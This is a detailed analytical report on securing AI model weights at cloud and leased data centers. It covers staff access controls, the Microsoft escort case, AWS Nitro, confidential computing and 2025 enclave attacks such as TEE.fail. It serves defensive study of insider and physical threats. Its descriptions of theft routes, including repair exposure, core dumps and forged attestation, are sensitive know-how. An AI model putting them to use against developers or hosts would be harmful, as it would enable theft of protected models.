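The technicians at some of these sites may be Fluidstack employees. In a job advertisement titled *Hardware Operator*, Fluidstack seeks people in Buffalo and New Lebanon, New York, who can install servers, replace parts and work with the servers' baseboard management controllers. Buffalo is in the same part of the state as Lake Mariner, but the advertisement doesn't name the site or the customer, so it doesn't establish who employs the technicians at Anthropic's New York site. A partner could also subcontract the work.

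Before a site opens, Anthropic's *Lead, Data Center Security Delivery (Construction to Operations)* must verify that the operating company has its guards, procedures and alarm systems in place and is meeting its contractual security duties. The person in this job can withhold approval, which is an advantage over renting a finished cloud service. Anthropic has less leverage once the site is serving customers, because closing it would take away computing capacity that Anthropic badly needs.

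### The companies behind OpenAI's Abilene site

OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, shows how many companies can be involved in providing computing for a model. Lancium, an energy and land developer, prepared the campus and its power supply. Crusoe builds the data centers and has financed them through a joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the buildings, fills them with Nvidia chips and sells the computing to OpenAI.

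OpenAI's purpose-built campus has few outsiders on site, but OpenAI is still a cloud customer because Oracle's administrators run the servers. OpenAI buys the computing from Oracle, which leases the site from Crusoe. If OpenAI wanted stricter checks at the gate, it would ordinarily have to get them from Crusoe through Oracle's lease.

The following table separates ownership from operation at five projects. "Unclear" means that the announcements and filings discussed here do not settle the matter.

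| Project | Building owner | Chip owner | Operator | Employer of the server technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Fluidstack, Texas and New York | Unclear | Unclear | Fluidstack, for at least some services | Unclear, possibly Fluidstack |
| Anthropic, Hawesville | TeraWulf | Unclear | Unclear for the servers | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Theseus sites | Theseus, for Macquarie's funds and GIC | Unclear | Theseus for the buildings, unclear for the servers | Unclear |
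| OpenAI, Abilene | Crusoe and its investors | Oracle | Crusoe for the buildings, Oracle for the servers | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Pike County | SB Energy | Unclear | SB Energy for the building, unclear for the servers | Unclear |

The last column matters because a technician with a valid badge and basic tools can get closer to the model weights than an investor who owns half the campus. It is also the hardest column to fill in from public documents.

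### Financiers' rights to the site

Lenders and guarantors can also acquire rights to enter a site, usually when something goes wrong. Cooley reports that Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations at Lake Mariner. For another Fluidstack site, a document in TeraWulf's *Form 10-K* records that Google wanted an option to take over Fluidstack's lease if Fluidstack defaulted. Google also sought a way, in some circumstances, to take over the landlord's position and the agreements for running the premises.

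A related contract on Law Insider lets Google enter the tenant's space for four months after Google buys equipment there, so that it can remove the equipment. These terms don't give Google's staff everyday access, but they would apply when an operator may be short of money and losing staff. If the equipment had held a developer's weights, someone would have to wipe or destroy the disks before Google, a rival developer, removed the equipment.

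Google has similar ties to Anthropic's own projects. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic took a $35 billion loan to lease chips at five data centers with Google's backing. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. None of this shows that these companies have a right to enter Anthropic's sites, but Anthropic should know what each guarantor or chip owner could claim after a default.

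Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors, that some infrastructure partners rely on outside financing and may deliver capacity late or not at all if that financing becomes unavailable. If a partner defaults, a financial rescue could put a new operator in charge of a site that Anthropic approved under the old one.

### Whether leaving the cloud improves security

Leaving the cloud most clearly improves security against other tenants and against a rival's administrators. A developer that uses its own or leased machines in a single-tenant building shares no servers with other tenants and can keep the management network to itself. The landlord may not be an additional party, because hyperscalers and neoclouds also rent buildings from landlords.

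Dedicated sites can also replace capacity bought in a hurry. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Anthropic's plan to use Anthropic Direct to "backfill" short-term computing as its own infrastructure comes online. A developer has more time to inspect a site it commissioned years ahead than one it needs next month.

But the developer also has to do security work that a hyperscaler has practiced for years. Anthropic's *Data Center Security Engineer* sets the goal of giving the company's engineers the same security they would get from a hyperscaler, including machines that can prove what software they started with. Many of the rules meant to achieve this still "depend on procedural compliance rather than technical enforcement". For example, a procedure may require a technician to get a work order before opening a rack, but a bribed technician can ignore it, while technical enforcement would keep the rack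 locked until the work order exists.

Anthropic wants the new engineer to automate partly manual steps, such as disconnecting a suspect machine from the network and tying physical access to work orders. It also does not want a repaired machine to return to service solely on the site operator's word. These plans are sensible when a developer does not fully trust the site operator, and they could eventually give Anthropic more control than it has in another company's cloud.

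Incident response is another weak point. In its advertisement for a crisis manager, Anthropic admits that what counts as an incident, who hears about it and how they report it vary by site and vendor. A guard at one campus might therefore report a forced rack door immediately, while a guard at another dismisses it as a maintenance problem. Job advertisements focus on what a company has yet to fix, and Anthropic may have fixed some of these problems since. Its advertisements are still good evidence that its early sites started without the established procedures of a large cloud company.

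The pace of building makes this harder. Fluidstack tells applicants that they will run operations "inside a live construction zone". On a campus that opens in phases, construction crews may still be working on one hall while another already holds model weights. Anthropic assigns staff to vet contractors and protect installed equipment during construction, but a site with temporary fences and a changing workforce is harder to secure than a finished building.

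Global Data Center Hub expects Anthropic's 20-year power contracts to outlast several generations of chips. Each replacement will bring back construction traffic, and crews will have to remove thousands of servers, account for every disk and install new machines next to others that are still running.

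## What the provider's staff can reach

A developer depends on the host's staff whether it rents servers or leases a whole building. Few of those employees could copy a model's weights during a normal workday, but several groups of them already have part of the access a thief would need.

### Who can touch a hosted cluster

The table below shows what each group can typically reach and which records would reveal misuse. Hosts divide these jobs differently, and a small neocloud may give several to one engineer.

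| Group | What it can reach | What would reveal misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Doors, keys, badge and camera systems | Badge records and footage, if someone other than the guards reviews them |
| Remote hands | Servers, disks, cables | Work orders, rack alarms, disk counts |
| Chip and server makers' engineers | Failed parts, firmware, diagnostic files | Visitor records, firmware checks, disk counts |
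| Network staff | Switches, traffic, often the management network | Traffic records, logs of changed settings |
| Reliability engineers | Host software, management network, logs, backups | Records of commands and approvals |
| Support agents | Customer tickets, account details, some logs | Access records with no matching ticket |
| Subcontractors | Whatever the job they fill requires | The same records, if each person has a separate account |
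| Executives | Little directly, but they can order staff to grant access or change the rules | Unexplained exceptions, complaints from staff |

Guards and technicians already have access to the hardware, but they need technical skill, or an accomplice who has it, to copy the weights. A stolen disk is useless to them if the developer encrypted it and kept the key elsewhere.

Reliability engineers, who keep large systems running, are better placed because they can work from a desk. In Google's internal cluster system, Borg, staff act through "production roles". According to a Google document updated in June 2026, anyone who holds a role can read, change or delete the role's data and run programs with its authority. Engineers may need this access to restore a failing service, but a thief would want it too.

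Support agents usually see little of a customer's data. Google (2020) described four groups of staff: representatives who answer calls and emails, technical support engineers, and the software and reliability engineers who handle the hardest faults. Support staff saw only less sensitive details, such as the names of storage areas. But during an outage, Google's staff could use tools that reached customer data directly, such as to restore a backup. A backup of the weights is as useful to a thief as the copy in service, and reading it does not disturb the running model.

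Diagnostic files can also expose a model. When a program crashes, the machine can save the contents of the program's memory in a file called a core dump, which helps engineers find the fault. On a server that was running a model, this file could contain part of the weights. Google disables core dumps to protect secrets such as administrator keys, even though this makes debugging harder. Network engineers who record traffic to trace a fault may also capture customer data unintentionally. If the developer encrypts its traffic, the engineers can see only where the data goes and how much there is.

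Engineers from the chip and server makers are easy to overlook because the developer may have no contract with them. They visit the data center when the host cannot fix a fault, or they receive the broken part in their own workshop.

### One repair, from fault to return to service

Repairs regularly bring outsiders into contact with machines that hold model weights. The steps below combine three published procedures: NVIDIA's *Break-Fix Architecture*, a design for clouds that rent out its GPUs; *Node repair*, a customer guide from the neocloud Together AI; and Ahner's *The GPU fleet that fixes itself* (2026), which describes Nscale's repairs.

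1. A GPU starts to produce errors. The developer's own health checks may catch the fault, if it has agreed to run them. The operator also checks the server through the management network while the developer is using it. The developer trusts the operator's staff to use that connection only for maintenance.
2. Software diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. At Together AI, the customer can approve each repair or let the system go ahead alone. A customer that approves is relying on the provider's evidence that the fault is real.
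3. The cluster stops sending new work to the server and ends or moves the jobs on it. A reboot leaves temporary files in place. If the system moves the work to another machine, the customer loses its local data and its view of the old server, and must trust the provider to erase the disks.
4. If software cannot fix the fault, a technician receives a ticket. At Nscale, it gives the hall, rack and slot and the exact work to do. The developer trusts the technician to open that server and no other.
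5. The technician reseats a component or swaps an optical connector. This is the moment of greatest physical exposure, because the rack is open for a legitimate reason and an open door on camera looks normal.
6. Sometimes the hardware has to go back to its maker. At Together AI, a person always starts this kind of removal. The developer then depends on whoever packs the shipment to account for every disk.
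7. Automated tests confirm that the server works, and it returns to service. A server with altered firmware could pass a test of speed and reliability, so without a separate firmware check the developer is still trusting the technician from step 5.

Automation reduces the number of people involved in repairs. According to Ahner, many faults at Nscale can be fixed without anyone touching the hardware, and the company permanently records each repair in the server's history. These features are meant to get servers working again quickly, but they also help security because an investigator can look up who was supposed to open a machine and why. However, the repair software needs broad powers over the whole fleet, so it becomes more important to watch the few engineers who maintain it.

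Together AI's approval step likewise protects running jobs from interruption and was not built to guard secrets. A developer could ask to send its own employee to every physical repair, but that would be hard to sustain because Together AI allows up to 15% of the servers in a large cluster to be under repair at once. Most faults, however, are temporary and need only a reboot.

### Background checks, cages and alarms

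An employer can use a background check to find a criminal record or an invented work history before someone starts a job, but not to predict whether that person will later accept a bribe.

Cages and cameras work best against people who have no reason to be near a machine. Google has described stronger barriers in its own data centers, including portals that admit one person at a time after a badge check and eye scan. Google also tracks every hard drive and posts a guard whenever a shipment arrives or leaves.

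Google assumes that some attackers will already have permission to be on the data center floor, so it removes or disables exposed ports, encrypts stored data and sometimes encloses racks in locked cabinets with alarms. If a rack door and then a server's case open unexpectedly, the system can wipe sensitive data, cut the rack off from the network and move its work elsewhere.

Google's conclusion that even an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data" is too strong. The response depends on the sensors working and on the software distinguishing an attack from a repair, and an attack by a dishonest technician with a valid ticket looks like a repair. The design would still stop someone who opens a rack without a ticket, and it acts within moments, while a camera often helps only after the theft.

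### Second approvals and temporary access

For staff who work remotely, the main safeguard is to remove their standing access. Google calls its version "No Persons". An engineer who needs special access must request it, give a reason, and get approval from an authorized colleague. Approval typically lasts less than a day. Engineers usually work through a "safe proxy", a tool that runs only a fixed set of commands, instead of getting general control of a machine. Harmless commands, such as listing how busy the machines are, run immediately, but reading or deleting data needs a second person's approval.

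Most of Google's engineers can no longer open a command line on production machines. A few teams that work on low-level systems still can, with a colleague's approval. Google lets someone act alone only when staff would otherwise be locked out of their own systems. It keeps the keys for this emergency access offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records everything the user types.

These rules are stricter than NVIDIA's requirement that two people take part in high-risk actions, because they also limit which commands an approved engineer can run. Under both approaches, though, an approver who handles many requests from trusted colleagues may stop reading them closely, and two people can conspire. Recording helps identify the culprit, but only afterwards.

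Google also acknowledges that some services adopt its latest controls more slowly than others, and it keeps a register of approved exceptions. A developer that rents from Google would need to find out which controls cover its own servers, because it cannot tell from the general description.

### Asking the customer first

Hyperscalers can also make the customer one of the approvers. Microsoft's version, Customer Lockbox, covers Azure virtual machines, storage and its managed Kubernetes service, among other services. A Microsoft engineer who cannot solve a problem with ordinary tools requests higher permissions. If the work requires direct access to customer data, Microsoft emails the customer's designated approvers, who can read the support ticket and approve or refuse. If they don't respond within four days, the request expires.

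Refusing requests by default is a good design, but it works only if the right person reads the emails. Miller (2026), an independent analyst of Microsoft's products, advises companies to send requests only to the necessary approvers, because people who receive too many alerts start to ignore them.

Customer Lockbox also has exceptions. Microsoft does not ask for approval in emergencies, such as a major outage or a security incident. It also does not ask when an engineer comes across customer data by accident while fixing something else, or when it receives a legal demand for the data. Microsoft says emergency access is rare and seldom involves customer data, but engineers have the broadest access and the least time for checks during an emergency.

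Google's Access Transparency service shows customers what Google's staff did with their data, and a separate service, Access Approval, lets customers decide in advance whether to allow access. According to Google's *Overview of Access Approval*, customers can revoke an approval that is still active. In an urgent outage, however, Google may approve its own request and record it as automatic. A customer can prevent this by requiring approvals signed with a key it controls and also using Key Access Justifications, a service that lets it allow or refuse each use of its encryption keys.

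The logs have gaps too. Google's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists several kinds of access that produce no entry, including work by Google's standard automated systems and cases where the law forbids Google to tell the customer. Access Approval has the same exclusions. Google's *Supported services* warns that staff access to the company's platform for building and running AI systems "isn't always logged".

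These services best protect developers from careless or curious staff doing routine support. An engineer who intends to steal weights would look for a route that does not create a request, such as the management network or a disk being sent for repair. Closing those routes requires hardware that keeps data unreadable even to the operator.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented failure to supervise a cloud provider's staff involved the US Defense Department. In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the department's cloud systems. These systems held some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations.

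The department requires people who handle such data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Officials suggested that Microsoft hire Americans to maintain the cloud, according to Indy Crowley, who negotiated with them as a Microsoft program manager. He told ProPublica that this would have made the service too expensive, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance".

Under the escort system, an engineer in China took a support ticket and met an American escort on a video call. The engineer explained the job, such as a firewall change or a software fix, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. The engineer never operated the system directly, which was the basis for Microsoft's statement that its global staff had "no direct access" to customer data or systems.

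The escorts had security clearances but often lacked the skill to judge what they were pasting. The staffing company Insight Global advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with a clearance required and specific technical skills "highly preferred". Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's staff in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a harmful script had an innocent name like "fix_servers.sh", escorts "would have no idea". He saw their role as providing a witness and a recording, and argued that the engineers in China could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

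Federal guidelines already called for escorts who were technically qualified as well as cleared for maintenance work inside government offices. Microsoft also relied on safeguards including automated code reviews, activity logs and an internal approval process called Lockbox, in which a Microsoft employee in the United States reviewed requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, said these safeguards left minimal risk. ProPublica found no proof that anyone had used the arrangement to attack the government, but escorts with too little technical skill could have missed an attack, so this is weak evidence that none happened.

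A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica that they had opposed the idea before it started, and an escort at Insight Global said they had warned Microsoft repeatedly over several years. In 2024, Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained about the arrangement to a Defense Department hotline. The inspector general's office at the department's IT agency interviewed him, closed the case and passed it to the agency's management.

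Microsoft said that it had disclosed the escorts to the government. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. Several paragraphs described screened staff accompanying unscreened staff, but they did not mention China, foreign engineers or the use of contractors as escorts. An official could therefore approve the plan without learning the most alarming fact, which was that some of the engineers were in China.

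Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's systems the same month the arrangement became public. It confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts in a government cloud that served other federal departments. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, ProPublica reported.

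In September, the Pentagon barred suppliers from using staff in China on its cloud systems. It also required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they supervise, and required logs to identify the escort and the foreign worker, the worker's country and the commands run, according to ProPublica. A law signed in December told Hegseth to prohibit people in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from having direct or indirect access to those systems. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked that month how the investigation and audit were progressing.

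The requirement that escorts be qualified does the most to fix the underlying weakness, because an engineer in Texas could fool an unqualified escort as easily as one in China could. Microsoft also hosts models from Anthropic and OpenAI. ProPublica's reporting does not show that engineers in China worked on servers holding either company's weights, but a developer that accepts "escorted access" in a contract should ask who the escort is and whether that person can understand the commands.

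### Staff and contractors who misused access

Some cloud company employees have abused the access their jobs gave them. In September 2010, Google confirmed that it had fired an engineer for breaking its privacy rules, after the website Gawker reported that he had accessed teenagers' accounts. He was a reliability engineer, one of the few people who needed deep access to keep services running. Gawker reported that Google learned of his behavior from complaints, which suggests that the company had not detected it from its logs. Google said it would spend more time auditing its logs.

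Another Google engineer, Linwei Ding, worked on software for the company's AI data centers and took confidential files about its chips and systems. According to the US indictment, he copied text into a notes program on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. A colleague also scanned his badge at a Google office while he was in China, so entry records showed him at work. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Neither man stole a cloud customer's model, but both cases show how an insider's activity can look normal to those monitoring it.

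An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 also involved a contractor, though not one at a data center. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access the same day. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for a company that evaluates models for Anthropic. The group kept using the model regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity work.

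Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor. The reports describe people using the model through a contractor's login, without stealing its weights or entering a host's servers, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the account.

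## Technical measures that keep the operator out

Building servers that give staff no way to reach a customer's data is a stronger measure than approvals and logs. Amazon has done part of this by removing its engineers' logins. Confidential computing goes further and is meant to keep data unreadable even to someone who controls the machine.

### Servers that staff cannot log in to

Amazon's design, Nitro, has supported every virtual server launched since early 2018 on EC2, Amazon's server rental service. Dedicated cards control the server and its connections to disks and networks, a security chip checks the firmware at startup, and a deliberately small hypervisor keeps customers' virtual servers separate. According to Amazon, nobody can log in to the system underneath a customer's virtual server, read the customer's memory or open data on encrypted disks. Engineers who maintain the servers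 can use only a fixed set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

AWS hired the British security consultancy NCC Group to review this design in late 2022. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the resulting report, assess seven claims:

1. AWS employees cannot log in to the underlying server.
2. The administrative commands cannot reach customer content there.
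3. Employees cannot read content on a server's own disks or on encrypted storage volumes.
4. Employees cannot read encrypted network traffic.
5. Every administrative command requires authentication and authorization.
6. Every use of a command leaves a log entry.
7. Servers run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

The reviewers concluded that Nitro's design fully supports all seven. They also found that it has no emergency procedure for bypassing security, whereas Google keeps one for its own systems. A malicious employee with access to the commands could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

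NCC Group reviewed only the design. Its consultants interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, watched shared screens and read internal documents on an AWS system. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in depth how AWS had built any component. They also excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, the firmware and the physical security of the data centers. Redford and Kuan state that NCC Group cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told it or confirm that the working system matches the design.

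AWS later wrote that the report had "affirmed our claims". That is fair as far as the design goes, but the review doesn't show what would happen if someone opened a Nitro server and attached equipment to it. NCC Group's *AWS EKS Security Claims* (2025) is another architecture review that AWS commissioned, covering Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

Redford and Kuan also give no assurance about changes AWS might later choose, or be forced, to make. AWS writes and signs Nitro's software, so its management could order a new version with weaker protections. That would be much harder to hide than a bribe to one engineer, because several people would have to write, review and release the change. Still, a developer that relies on Nitro is trusting Amazon as a company. Nitro is Amazon's own hardware, so a developer that moves to a neocloud or a leased site needs another way to keep the operator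 out.

### How encrypted weights reach the chip

Confidential computing lets a developer rely more on the chip maker and less on the host. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, cannot read. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. The processor can also produce a signed report of the software it has started so that a remote party can check it, a process called remote attestation.

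*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how to run a trained model inside an enclave. The design assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's storage and network. The table shows how the weights move from the developer to the running model.

| Step | What happens | What the developer must trust |
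|---|---|---|
| 1. Encryption | The developer encrypts the weights and uploads them to the host's storage | The encryption, and the machines that held the weights before it |
| 2. Startup | The host starts a small loading program inside an enclave | The program's code, any outside software in it, and the computers that built it |
| 3. Proof | The processor signs a report identifying the program, which includes a new public key | The chip's design, its maker, and the secrecy of the chip's signing key |
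| 4. Check | A key service compares the report with its list of approved programs | The service's software, and everyone who can edit the list |
| 5. Key release | The service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it | The enclave keeping the matching private key to itself |
| 6. Decryption | The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips | The connection to the AI chips, and the protection of their memory |
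| 7. Use | The model answers requests | The loading program sending out answers and never weights |

The loading program in step 2 needs no secrets of its own, so the developer and the host can both inspect its source code. They need to know that the finished program matches that code. If the host builds it alone, the developer cannot rule out a hidden function that reveals the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that always produces an identical file from the same code, so that each side can build the program and compare results. Once someone finds a flaw in a version, the developer must remove that version from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start it, pass the check and exploit the flaw to take the weights.

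The location of the key service matters just as much. The host's own service is the most convenient, but the host has physical access to it, which defeats the purpose of keeping the host out. An intruder in the developer's cloud account could also decrypt the weights simply by editing the rules for releasing the key. Running the service on the developer's own machines avoids both problems, but the developer must build it securely and connect to it over an outside network. CoreWeave's planned Remote Key Encryption would similarly keep the key with the customer, but attestation adds a check on the machine requesting it.

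Another option is to run the key service inside an enclave, so that the key is created there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. Such a service is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose everything in memory when they shut down.

For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This would suit a model with few users better than a busy commercial one, since a server needs the key again each time it is restarted or repaired.

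### Support on NVIDIA, Google and Amazon chips

Confidential computing protects a frontier model only if it covers the AI chips, because those chips use the model's weights in their computations. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its H100, which shipped in 2023 according to a timeline from Unmitigated Risk. On the newer Blackwell chips, the mode also encrypts traffic between GPUs in the same server. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that Blackwell's isolation depends on the enclave in the server's main processor. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore undermine the protection on an NVIDIA chip.

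Commercial products already use this combination. *Confidential Computing Primer*, from the AI developer Cohere, describes a Cohere product that runs models in an Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine and extends the protection to the GPU, mainly to hide customers' prompts and the model's responses. NVIDIA has published a reference design that lets a developer keep exclusive control of its model's weights on machines that its customer runs.

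Google announced confidential servers with NVIDIA H100s in May 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk. Support on Google's own TPUs is less clear. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda by staff of Irregular, RAND and other organizations, lists NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI300, and Amazon's Nitro and Trainium as hardware that projects can use now. The list does not include TPUs.

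Gekker and colleagues do not specify whether Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, has its own enclave or relies on the rest of the server. A chip without its own enclave can still join one on the main processor, but the weights then travel to the chip unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight". A developer that rents Trainium chips should therefore find out which connections Amazon encrypts.

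The large developers are still building these systems. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working together to bring confidential computing into everyday service on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on AWS. Some servers holding Claude's or ChatGPT's weights may not have this protection yet.

### What it costs in speed

Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing when serving a model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with the protection on and off. The server had eight NVIDIA B200 chips and an Intel processor with TDX. With the protection on, a model with 229 billion parameters produced about 1.5% less output on four chips and about 3% less on eight. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low figures,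 but they describe their test in detail and also report the bad results.

Those bad results were slowdowns of 30% to 40%, mostly with standard software settings. The delay came from communication, because encryption added about 12 microseconds to each command from the main processor to a GPU. The calculations themselves took no longer. The delay adds up in software that sends many small commands. In one artificial test, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long, but bundling all the commands together cut the slowdown to 4%.

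Training was 10% to 13% slower on the same eight chips. GPUs constantly exchange partial results during training, and encrypting that traffic caused the entire slowdown. On a large training run, 10% of the computing time is worth a lot of money, but a developer might accept that cost to protect a model that is expensive to replace.

That figure is not a reliable estimate for a cluster of thousands of chips, because Asad and Grunseid tested a single server. A large training run also sends data between servers, and they did not measure that traffic, which they expect to be structurally harder to protect. They also left out the time needed for attestation, which every server would have to complete before joining the run and again after a repair. Confidential mode disables NVIDIA's tools for tracing GPU activity so that they cannot leak data, which makes it harder for engineers to find out why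 a run has slowed down.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude both training and the connections between AI chips from their design. Excluding training leaves a large gap, because if a developer trains a model on ordinary rented servers, the host can copy the weights before the developer encrypts them in step 1. The paper suggests either securing the training servers as well as possible and destroying the unencrypted copy afterward, or training inside enclaves from the start. Gekker and colleagues list confidential training as work the field still has to do.

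### Three cheap attacks in 2025

In fall 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks that use inexpensive equipment to defeat the enclaves in widely used server processors. Each attack requires someone to fit a small device to the server's memory hardware. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then TEE.fail, which extended the work to newer machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the TEE.fail attack, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the Intel processors involved.

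| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 | No figure in Intel's notice | Physical access to the server |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory, and through them NVIDIA's confidential mode | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system |

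The TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but that a hobbyist could build their setup from secondhand parts.

TEE.fail does the most damage at step 3 of the process above. From a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, the researchers extracted the key that an Intel processor's attestation depends on, which let them sign false reports. They passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU programs without protection. A key service that received such a report would send the key to the weights to an unprotected machine, so the attacker would not have to break into the GPU.

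Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks are out of scope for these products. SecurityWeek reports that both companies published notices about TEE.fail. In its notice, Intel says the research does not change its position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it cannot fix current processors with an update, because the weakness is in the memory-encryption hardware. The researchers advise that users of enclaves "must ensure they trust their cloud".

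### Newer attacks and the first responses

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes how software alone can extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The chip's attestation key comes from that secret, so the attack threatens attestation, as TEE.fail does. Unlike TEE.fail, it needs no physical access, so a remote engineer could use it more easily and cameras would not record anyone opening a rack. A developer that knows which processors its host uses can protect itself by refusing to release keys to Milan machines.

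The main response to physical attacks so far is to check where a machine is. Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware. *TEE Anchor* instead proposes that the organization managing a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique identity number. The key service checks this certificate along with the usual attestation report, and the extra check adds about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for machine owners, and AMD supplies special keys to registered cloud providers.

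These certificates stop an outsider who buys a server, attacks it at home and pretends it is in an Amazon data center, but they do not stop Amazon itself. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines and leaves physical security to the organization.

A developer that owns or leases its chips could adapt the same idea by signing certificates for its own processors and refusing to release keys to any others, including the host's spare machines. A dishonest technician would then have to attack one of the certified servers inside the developer's site, where the developer may control the cameras and door records. This would reduce the opportunity for an attack, though the landlord's staff could still have reason to enter.

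### When the attacker owns the building

Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security promises because they expect the data center to keep attackers away from the hardware. That is reasonable when the attacker is an outside hacker, but a malicious host can attach a device to the server it is supposed to guard. KU Leuven names data center maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes for an attack, and warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

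The host also has advantages that university researchers lack. It can practice on identical machines, pass off the attack as a repair, and decide who reviews the camera footage. In many arrangements it already has the control over the operating system that TEE.fail requires. Because it also stores the encrypted weights, it needs only the key, which is short enough to write on paper, and does not have to move terabytes past the developer's network monitors.

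Even so, the measures make theft considerably harder. With a well-built enclave, an engineer who could otherwise copy a model remotely needs special equipment, an unusual skill and usually an accomplice at the server rack. Defenders of the large clouds are right that physical access to a server does not by itself give someone access to its data. An executive who wanted to steal a model would have to involve several people, any of whom could report it.

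The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that a thief would have to break the same protections that keep users' queries private. A host caught doing this would damage its relationship with one AI developer and also a service it sells to banks and governments. This deters the host only if someone can detect the theft, and the host often holds the evidence.

The stated aim of confidential computing is to make an attack uneconomical. The 2025 results are serious by that standard, because $1,000 of equipment is trivial compared with the value of a frontier model. An attacker also needs expertise and planning and risks exposure, which should deter most employees and many companies but not a state intelligence service. RAND's requirements for the top two levels include enclaves that resist physical attack, and the affected Intel and AMD processors do not meet that requirement.

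Current enclaves defend well against the host's remote staff but less well against a technician with physical access to the servers. They cannot by themselves protect weights from a host whose leadership is determined to steal them. That threat is also central to a dispute over Anthropic's security commitments. Enclaves are most useful at sites where the developer, rather than the host, controls the rack alarms and entry records, because a physical attack there is more likely to leave evidence that the host cannot erase.

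### Secure weight modules

Some researchers want to replace the enclave with a device designed to stay secure even when an attacker has physical possession of it. Gekker and colleagues call it a secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. It would accept requests and return answers, but would have no command for reading the weights.

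Today's enclaves depend on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the model. A proposed alternative is a module with no operating system, hypervisor or graphics driver. Its chip could perform only the operations needed to run a model, and the weights would sit in a separate memory that the developer could write to only once. If sensors detected an attempt to open the case, the module would erase its secrets. Because the chip would do so little, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its most important protections work. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

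Banks already use small sealed devices to guard encryption keys, but a frontier model needs powerful chips that use a lot of electricity and must exchange data quickly. Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping the loss of speed below 10%. They cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production.

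The module would also make maintenance harder, because engineers would still need to fix its firmware, replace keys and diagnose faults without creating a new way to extract the weights. The module would not stop someone from sending a model many questions and training an imitation on the answers. Gekker and colleagues propose limiting the detail in each answer and watching for suspicious patterns of requests, but they regard the problem as unsolved.

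## Isolation between customers at neoclouds

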